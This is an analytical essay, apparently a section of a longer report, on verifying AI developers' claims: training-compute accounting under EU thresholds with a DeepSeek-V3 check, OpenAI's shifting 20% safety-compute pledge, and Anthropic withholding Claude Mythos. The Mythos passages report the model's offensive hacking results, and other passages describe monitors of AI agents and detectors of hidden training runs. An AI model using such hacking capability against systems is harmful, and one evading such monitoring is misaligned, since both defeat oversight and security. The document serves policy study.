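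The thresholds discourage developers from exaggerating their compute to make a model look impressive, because doing so could bring these duties on them. This deterrent applies only when the true figure is below the threshold and the reported figure is above it. A false report of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP triggers no duties, and a model already over the threshold incurs no further duties for extra FLOP.

### Two ways to estimate compute

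The Commission's guidelines describe two methods. The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's maximum operations per second, and U is utilization, the share of that maximum the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which can each do at most 989 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilization of 50%, that gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and at 35% it would be 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

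The architecture method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

The two methods use different inputs, so outsiders can check one set of figures against the other if a developer publishes its chip-hours as well as the size of its model and training data.

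### Checking DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed performance comparable to that of leading closed models, for a total training cost of $5.576 million. It also gave everything needed for the check:

| Input | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
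| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion |
| Pre-training (the main stage) | 2,664,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 hours |
| Post-training | 5,000 hours |
| Assumed rental price | $2 per chip-hour |

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any one token. The relevant P is therefore 37 billion:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

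That is about a third of the EU threshold. The Commission offers the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Entering 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. The chip-hours rule out that figure, because the chips would have had to run at more than three times the maximum speed of their fastest mode.

The 2,664,000 hours come to 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by this gives 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can do about 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so the implied utilization is 35%. DeepSeek did most of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast, so the utilization is about 17% of that higher maximum.

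*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the training computation at 250 billion operations per token. The short formula gives 222 billion because it omits the calculations that relate tokens to one another. With the higher count, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and utilization is 39%, which matches the lower of the two measured figures in the paper. The paper also reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which almost exactly matches the technical report.

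An outside estimate is also close. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

The headline cost of $5.576 million is the three stages' total of 2,788,000 hours multiplied by $2 an hour. The arithmetic is right, but the hourly price is an assumption. The outside estimate was only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

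These checks make DeepSeek's reported chip-hours credible for a model of V3's size trained on the reported amount of data. Even at full 8-bit speed, the training would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so a claim of 300,000 could not have been true. The checks can't rule out that DeepSeek understated both the tokens and the hours by the same factor. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the other two figures come from DeepSeek. If the company had used twice as many tokens and hours as it reported, the implied utilization would still be 35%.

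At V3's utilization and price, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $16 million, which is a serious barrier for a university but not for a large technology company.

### What the $5.6 million left out

The technical report states that its total covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and experiments, including any failed attempts before the official run. By DeepSeek's account, the run itself never had to go back to an earlier saved version. The total also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the cluster. DeepSeek counted 57 days' use of 2,048 chips at $2 per chip per hour. Buying those chips at, say, $30,000 each would have cost $61 million.

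DeepSeek's $6 million figure for the cost of V3 attracted wide attention, often as the price of building a leading model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) called it misleadingly low, mainly because of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series as a teacher to improve V3's reasoning, but didn't include the cost of training that model. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much greater than $6 million.

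It is hard to say how much V3's full cost exceeds the reported figure. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, another model in the series, used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. If V3's teacher needed a similar amount, that stage would add only about $1 million to V3's cost. The teacher also needed its own base model, and whether to count that model's cost toward V3's depends on what else DeepSeek used it for. The excluded experiments may well have cost more than the teacher's reinforcement learning, but the technical report gives no figure for them.

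DeepSeek's number fits the available evidence as a count of chip-hours for a defined piece of work, but it was much too low as an estimate of what a rival would have to spend to build such a model from scratch. DeepSeek disclosed the exclusions in the same passage as the total, but others repeated the total without them.

### How understated compute inflates efficiency

A developer can also compete on efficiency, the capability it gets from each FLOP. Efficiency is the score divided by training compute, so a developer can inflate it by underreporting compute, without changing the score.

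*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard metric, the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It proposes this metric as one sign of whether AI is speeding up AI research, and suggests measuring it for both training and running the model.

Suppose reaching a certain score took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 5 × 10²⁴ this year. The true reduction is 50%, a twofold gain. If the developer omits half of this year's compute, perhaps because a teacher model used it, the reported reduction is 75%, a fourfold gain. In general, omitting a share s of this year's compute multiplies the apparent gain by 1/(1 − s). A developer that made no progress could therefore report a 50% reduction by moving half its compute into an uncounted category. The error cancels if the developer omits the same share in both years,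 so the comparison is distorted when that share changes.

Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to publish the metric as evidence of their research ability, while lagging companies may hesitate. They note that an industry-wide average would be less sensitive. It would also give each company less reason to distort its own figure, since no single developer could advertise the result. However, readers could not use an average to compare developers.

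Even when developers count compute honestly, the metric depends on the scale at which it is measured. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer could choose the scale that makes its method look best. The metric also measures only how much compute a model needs to reach a given score, not the best score anyone can reach.

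Efficiency claims make training compute a weaker check on capability claims. A developer with an inflated score might otherwise have to explain how it reached that score with so little compute. If the market values efficiency, the low compute figure becomes a second selling point, and it also keeps the developer below the legal threshold. Other teams could test the claim by training a similar model, but for V3 that would cost millions of dollars and require comparable data.

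### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting cost and compute. Some close loopholes directly, while others keep the rules workable or avoid discouraging safety work. The last column compares them with the EU's approach:

| Principle | Problem it addresses | EU approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count everything the project used | Developers can move compute into teachers, discarded runs or data preparation | Counts discarded synthetic data, but not the training of teachers or reward models, or exploratory research |
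| 2. Leave out free, open resources from others | Their compute is often impossible to trace | Leaves out public synthetic data, but counts the training behind reused model weights |
| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Safety work could push a model over the line | Leaves out evaluations and safety testing that don't improve the model |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | Exact figures are sometimes unobtainable, for instance for another company's model | Allows a 30% margin |
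| 5. Require an itemized report that auditors can check | A single total can hide doubtful estimates and exemptions | Expects developers to document methods, assumptions and uncertainties |
| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Developers can swap human-written data, which costs a lot but uses no compute, for machine-generated data, or the reverse | Uses a compute threshold only |
| 7. Update thresholds and standards regularly | New training methods make old rules easy to avoid | Lets the Commission amend the threshold when necessary, with no fixed schedule |

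Two of the exemptions create loopholes. Under the second principle, a developer could publish a half-trained model and then exempt it as a freely available resource. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the six months before the project began. Under the third, a developer could relabel ordinary training as safety work, so they want the developer to write a justification that auditors can examine.

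The principles and EU practice differ most in how they treat teacher models. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher and 4 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller student, and sells only the student. Under the EU guidelines, the student's total is 4 × 10²⁴ plus the compute that the teacher used to generate private training data. That could leave the student well below the threshold, even though most of its ability came from a training run that used three times the threshold. One argument for exempting the rest of the teacher's compute is that a teacher may train five students, and adding its full compute to each student's total would count the same FLOP five times. Casper and colleagues mention that regulators could avoid this problem by regulating developers or families of models instead of single models.

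The rules for modifying someone else's model leave another gap. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally becomes responsible for a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original has systemic risk and the company can't know or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about the compute used for all of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

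### Why compute is becoming a worse proxy

Better accounting would not help much if compute stopped tracking capability. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team argue that the link has weakened since the EU drafted the AI Act, when pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute.

Training compute is a weak check on capability claims partly because some FLOP now add much more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes that o1 was GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning, which probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The two models also differed in how long they could think before answering, so the extra training doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, if models with such similar training compute can score 29 points apart, readers can't use a compute figure to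 detect an exaggeration of five or ten points.

A growing share of the relevant compute also falls outside the usual count. Besides teacher models, Epoch AI points to synthetic data and to reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, but the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not.

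Capability also depends on what happens after training. A model can do more if it has time to reason, can search the web or can run code, and none of this changes its training compute. The harness also affects what a model can do, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. This helps a regulator choose which models to examine, which is easier than verifying a claimed score.

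### Who could measure it independently

Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures from developers themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. The legal powers have grown since. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 let the EU's AI Office compel information and carry out inspections. An inspector would still need a reliable record to inspect. Ansari rates the main options as follows:

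| Method | What it can provide | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours, chip types, power and network use | Usable now | Miss privately owned chips and don't add up use across providers |
| Power monitoring | A rough estimate of total compute | Usable now for coarse detection | Can't by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| On-site inspection | A check on chips and records | Usable now | Takes a lot of labor and isn't continuous |
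| Meters on the chip | A direct count of operations | Needs research and development | No working prototype secure enough for regulators |
| Hardware attestation | A signed statement of what a chip ran | Needs research and development | Existing versions didn't cover many chips working together |

Cloud records are the easiest to use, because providers already keep them for billing. At DeepSeek-V3's training speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million H800-hours, and a provider could alert a regulator when a customer reached some fraction of that. A customer that spread its training over three providers might stay below each one's threshold. Cloud records wouldn't have helped with V3 itself, because DeepSeek trained it on its own cluster.

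A meter on the chip would work wherever the chip was. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them weak protection against a dishonest owner. Secure meters would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread.

In attestation, a sealed part of the chip signs a record of the chip's work. This could in principle show that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model or its data. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, attestation worked for single chips, but V3's training used 2,048 at once.

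Sensors outside the chip may be ready sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current supplied to a chip and trained a detector on permitted work. Running continuously, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster with 1,000 sensors would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. The detector can also fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work it depends on.

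All these methods measure the computing done on a set of machines, but a threshold applies to an individual model. A perfect meter on DeepSeek's cluster would have counted the experiments along with the official run, and someone would still have had to decide which experiments counted toward V3. It would also have missed any computers that DeepSeek had not declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, treats preventing undeclared computing as outside its scope.

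## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute for safety research

A developer can also promise part of its compute to safety research as evidence that it takes safety seriously. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intent).

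In the summary of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the main text, it promised the 20% "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the summary would have expected the new team to get the compute, but the main text allowed OpenAI to give some of it to other teams for work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

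The announcement was also a job advertisement. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Researchers who needed chips for their experiments had good reason to consider that figure when choosing an employer.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which then had about 25 members. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the members into its broader research arm. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

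A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got much less in OpenAI's quarterly budget. The team's researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Five sources said that the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had existed from the start.

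Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI has not published the team's compute allocation, but Leike's public complaint supports their account. OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a public reply and stressed rigorous testing of models under development.

In July 2024 five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the company's answer, that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. OpenAI's letter added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. Altman repeated the pledge at about the same time, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. By then the wording had changed several times:

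| Version | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, summary | Compute secured by July 2023 | The new team's effort |
| Announcement, main text | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams |
| Senators' question | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| OpenAI's reply | Computing resources secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company |
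| Altman's statement, as The Decoder reported it | OpenAI's computing resources | Safety measures |

OpenAI's reply agrees with the main text on one point, since the company had expected many teams to contribute. But "AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment and could include the work on current products that OpenAI had originally listed separately.

### One pledge, four amounts

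One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company holds 50,000 chips in the first year and triples its holdings every year. It then has 1,350,000 chips in the fourth year. The possible readings give very different results:

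| Reading | Chips for safety in year 1 | Chips for safety in year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company holds | 10,000 | 270,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the original chips, every year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 5% of the original chips, every year | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 500 | 8,500 | 0.5% |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, safety research gets 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. Even a company that dedicates 10,000 chips to safety throughout, a fifth of its original holdings, is using only 0.7% of its chips for safety by the fourth year. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it might include chips the company has ordered but not yet received.

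OpenAI's compute grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier, while the world total was also growing. An amount of compute fixed in July 2023 therefore became a smaller share of OpenAI's total.

The four-year period also made a breach hard to prove. If OpenAI could leave most of the allocation to the last year, it could refuse the team's requests in 2024 and still fulfill the pledge by July 2027.

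### Why the promise was cheap to make

In CSET's classification, the pledge was an attempt at "tying hands", meaning that it would hurt OpenAI only if OpenAI broke it. But no outsider measured how much compute OpenAI gave to safety research, and OpenAI set no penalty for missing the target.

Suppose a pledge brings a company $150 million in goodwill and easier hiring, and keeping it takes $300 million of chip time. One developer values the resulting research at $250 million and another at nothing. If outsiders discover a broken pledge, the company loses $200 million in reputation. Without an audit, they discover it half the time. Each developer's expected gain or loss, in millions of dollars, is then:

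| Developer | Keeps the pledge | Breaks it without an audit | Breaks it with a reliable audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the research | +100 | +50 | −50 |
| Doesn't value it | −150 | +50 | −50 |

Without an audit, both developers make the pledge and only one keeps it, so the announcement doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. If a reliable audit is added, the developer that doesn't want the research does best by promising nothing, so the pledge becomes informative even though the penalty hasn't changed.

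OpenAI's employees were best placed to notice a breach of the pledge, but they had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign agreements that let the company take back their equity if they criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was changing the paperwork.

The affair did OpenAI some harm. Kahn's report cast doubt on its other public commitments, and the senators demanded an explanation. But this happened about a year after the announcement, when the company had already benefited from the publicity.

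### Relabelling ordinary work as safety

A developer can also raise its reported safety share by counting more of its existing work as safety. Suppose it uses 3% of its compute for research on controlling future systems. It spends another 5% on training its chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which also makes the product more usable. Evaluations that regulators or large customers require take 4%, and monitoring its AI agents takes 8%. If it counts all of this as safety, it can report 20%.

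Each label is defensible, because all four activities can reduce harm. But only the first is the kind of research OpenAI promised in 2023, and the developer would have done much of the rest anyway. Relabelling also requires almost nothing of the developer, so k is very low in the first section's model of exaggeration, and even a modest reward for a higher share can produce a large exaggeration.

A percentage of compute can easily mislead when readers don't know the total it refers to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models for unauthorized access, data theft and similar behavior. OpenAI said the system uses compute equal to about 20% "of the inference compute being monitored" (inference is running a model rather than training it). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*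 notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute is monitored. If that share were a tenth, the system would use about 2% of the total. OpenAI gave no figure for alignment research.

The same company can report different safety shares depending on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research and development (R&D) on capabilities and 4% for other R&D. Another 4% runs classifiers that check for misuse, and the rest mostly serves customers or sits idle. If all the other R&D is safety research, its share is 4% of total compute or about 6% of R&D compute. Counting the classifiers as both safety and R&D raises these figures to 8% and about 11%.

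### What an auditor would need

An auditable version of the pledge might commit the company to using at least 20% of its chip-hours each quarter, counting both owned and rented machines, for safety research. It would also need a rule for work with more than one purpose, a list of excluded activities such as legally required evaluations, and a consequence for missing the target.

Dean and Larsen describe how such a count could work, although their main aim is to verify a slowdown in capability research:

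1. The company logs every workload, with its chip-hours, the person or account responsible, the type of chip, and details such as the code and data. It converts different chips to a common unit.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the workloads. Anything with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as non-capability work.
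4. An outside auditor checks the result, and the company publishes it somewhere that false statements carry a penalty, such as its financial disclosures.

The strict rule for mixed work removes much of the benefit of relabelling. In the invented example above, chatbot training could no longer count as safety research. But the rule also leaves some useful safety work out of the published share.

Dean and Larsen warn that a company could still misclassify projects or move work to computers that aren't counted. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all compute, the method could easily detect the cut they propose in capability research, from 66% to 20%, but it could not confirm a safety share of 4%, because the possible error would be larger than the share itself.

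Much of the necessary data probably exists already. Chan and colleagues expect leading developers to track compute closely to manage costs, and see classifying the work as the main difficulty. Companies may also classify the same work differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. The data could reveal a company's resources and productivity to competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting it confidentially to governments, possibly for publication as an industry-wide total.

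### The first published shares

In September 2026, Anthropic appears to have become the first leading developer to publish a measurement of how much of its AI research compute goes to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research compute and 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. The company plans to publish these measures regularly.

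Anthropic calculated the figures itself from a single week, and they covered only research compute. It could have chosen a favorable week, though 6% does not look impressive beside OpenAI's 20%. Publishing the figures regularly would make such selection harder. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes Anthropic's plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor these metrics.

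On the first day of news coverage, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the result as 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". This changed the definition of both the total used to calculate the percentage and the type of work counted.

Anthropic published a measurement without promising to maintain a minimum, and no leading developer appears to have committed to a measured minimum share of compute for safety research in 2025 or 2026.

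### Proposals for minimum shares

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants developers to promise 25% by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The percentage comes from nuclear power, where by ptd's account safety often takes at least 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. ptd considers even this modest beside plans that would limit capability research to less than 20% of compute.

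The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes separate minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models where the extra safety compute should come from. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces this to 51%. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well the safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. These results assume the compute is used for real safety research, so the risk would not fall if a developer met its minimum by relabelling chatbot training as safety research.

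A developer that gives up a quarter of its compute when its rivals do not may also fall behind them. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' commitments, suggests that in such cases each company promise to act once it is assured that all the other leading developers will do the same.

### Spending is not safety

The share of compute a developer uses for safety research doesn't measure how safe its models are. One company could devote 20% to poor experiments while another makes more progress with 5% and a few talented people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this problem, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. The Superalignment team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, despite its small compute allocation.

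For these reasons, the share of compute a developer uses for safety research is a poor substitute for testing its models. It is still better evidence of the developer's priorities than a statement of intent, provided that someone independent verifies it. A company that uses a fifth of its chip-hours for safety research can't use the same hours to train a more capable model or serve customers. The net sacrifice is smaller for a developer that values the research, much as earning a diploma is easier for the more productive workers in Spence's model. But if the research also improves products, a developer that cares nothing for safety can make up part of the loss through sales.

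## Holding back a model as evidence of its danger

A developer that keeps a finished model off the market gives up sales. If the developer also says the model is too dangerous to sell, the lost sales look like evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has twice held back a model, once to avoid starting a commercial race and once because of the model's hacking skills.

### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but didn't release it until afterward. A 2023 CSET report, *Decoding Intentions*, used this delay as an example of how a private company can make its safety claims credible. Releasing Claude first might have set off the hurried competition that ChatGPT later did. By waiting, Anthropic gave up future revenue, and the report argued that the company was not trying to win the money back through a larger market share.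 The report therefore classified the loss as an installment cost, which the sender of a signal pays over time and can't recover.

The argument has two weak points. Nobody can measure lost sales, so outsiders didn't know how large the loss was. A reputation for caution can also attract staff, investors and customers, so Anthropic might recover at least part of the loss. In any case, the delay was evidence of Anthropic's priorities, not of how dangerous Claude was.

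The report also compared Anthropic favorably with OpenAI, and one of its three authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI The Battle of the Board*, quotes the New York Times on an email in which Sam Altman said he had reprimanded Toner. Altman thought the report was dangerous to OpenAI while a federal agency was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the report as academic analysis.

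According to a New Yorker report cited in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then misrepresented some directors' views to others while trying to remove Toner. Altman reportedly called the approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board briefly dismissed Altman that November, and Toner lost the board seat when Altman returned. The paper was only one source of tension, and the directors never fully explained their decision.

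### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

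Anthropic gave model access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

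Some of the evidence was easy to check. Anthropic named three flaws or sets of flaws that software maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file describing the flaw. Once Anthropic reveals the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description existed in April. This stops the company from passing off later discoveries as early ones, although a hash can't show how serious a flaw is.

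### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model soon after the announcement. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

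The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

Anthropic's own tests had a similar limit. In one, the model wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser's code in 72% of attempts, but the setup left out some of the browser's defenses. Nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed, and without those bugs the rate fell to 4.4%. Quoting only the 72% figure exaggerates the threat to an up-to-date browser.

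In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend.

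### A sacrifice or an advertisement

Supporters thought the decision was expensive. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) argued that Anthropic was losing billions of dollars by not releasing the model. *AI 163 Mythos Quest* puts the company's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the start of the year, $19 billion at the end of February and $30 billion in early April. Wiblin saw this growth as a sign of how useful the previous model had become, and expected a better one to earn far more.

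Critics suspected that Anthropic was advertising a model it was not ready to sell. TPI Media Group reported in April that awe at the technology helped Anthropic's business and would make it more attractive to investors if it went public, as rumor had it. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) describes how the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how it could get access. The article lists three other ways in which a developer gains from restricting a model:

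- Rivals can't copy a model's abilities by training on its answers if they can't use it.
- A developer short of computing power can add customers only as capacity allows.
- Independent applications can't offer a model they have no access to, which pushes customers toward the developer's own products.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* extends the last point. A developer could keep its best model for itself and use it to build software that competes with its customers' products, although this would probably destroy its revenue from selling access.

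### How much revenue did Anthropic give up?

Anthropic was earning money at a rate of $30 billion a year, or about $2.5 billion a month. If a general release of Mythos had raised that by half, each month of waiting would have cost $1.25 billion in revenue. This assumes that Anthropic had spare chips to serve the new customers. It was already limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times, so it would have had to take chips from other uses to serve Mythos.

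The true loss is then the difference in what Anthropic could earn by running each model on the same chips. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If it also needed five times as much computing per token, Anthropic would have earned the same from either model and gave up almost nothing in the short run. If it needed only twice as much, Anthropic would have earned 2.5 times as much by serving Mythos, provided enough customers would pay the price.

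The Economist's article treats the high price as a sign that the model was hard to serve. Later prices neither confirm this nor rule it out. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) lists the later Claude Mythos 5 at $50, apparently per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25. The gap had shrunk from fivefold to twofold, either because Anthropic had made such models cheaper to run or because the first price included a large markup.

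The promised credits are also hard to value because Anthropic measured them at its own list price, which may be well above what the computing costs it. The $4 million in donations was cash, but it equaled little more than an hour of the company's revenue.

### Would a weaker model have cost less to withhold?

Withholding a model costs a developer less when the model is less capable, whereas Spence's diploma works as a signal because it costs less for more able workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model would earn $3 billion in a quarter and an ordinary one $300 million, and that a reputation for having built something too dangerous to sell is worth $1 billion. If the public believes both developers, the one with the dangerous model loses $2 billion by withholding it, while the one with the ordinary model gains $700 million. Giving partners credits also costs less when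 the model is less capable, because partners soon stop using a disappointing model and the developer never has to provide the rest.

Forgone revenue therefore can't by itself support a claim that a model is dangerous. The evidence that Mythos was dangerous came from people who could use it or check its results. An ordinary model would not have produced the results AISI got, and about 50 organizations with their own security staff would have noticed within weeks that it was ordinary.

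Withholding a model can still be evidence of caution after outsiders have confirmed that the model is dangerous. Suppose two developers have the same dangerous model, withholding it costs each $2 billion in sales, and a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to each. One developer values the harm it avoids at $1.5 billion and the other at nothing. The first gains $500 million by withholding and the second loses $1 billion, so only the cautious developer withholds. But if a shortage of chips cuts the lost sales to $400 million, both gain by withholding, and it no longer distinguishes them. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the size of the lost sales, which nobody outside Anthropic knows in its case.

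OpenAI's response also suggests that restricting access was not very costly. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it would offer a version of GPT-5.4 with enhanced hacking skills only to vetted users.

### What happened after April

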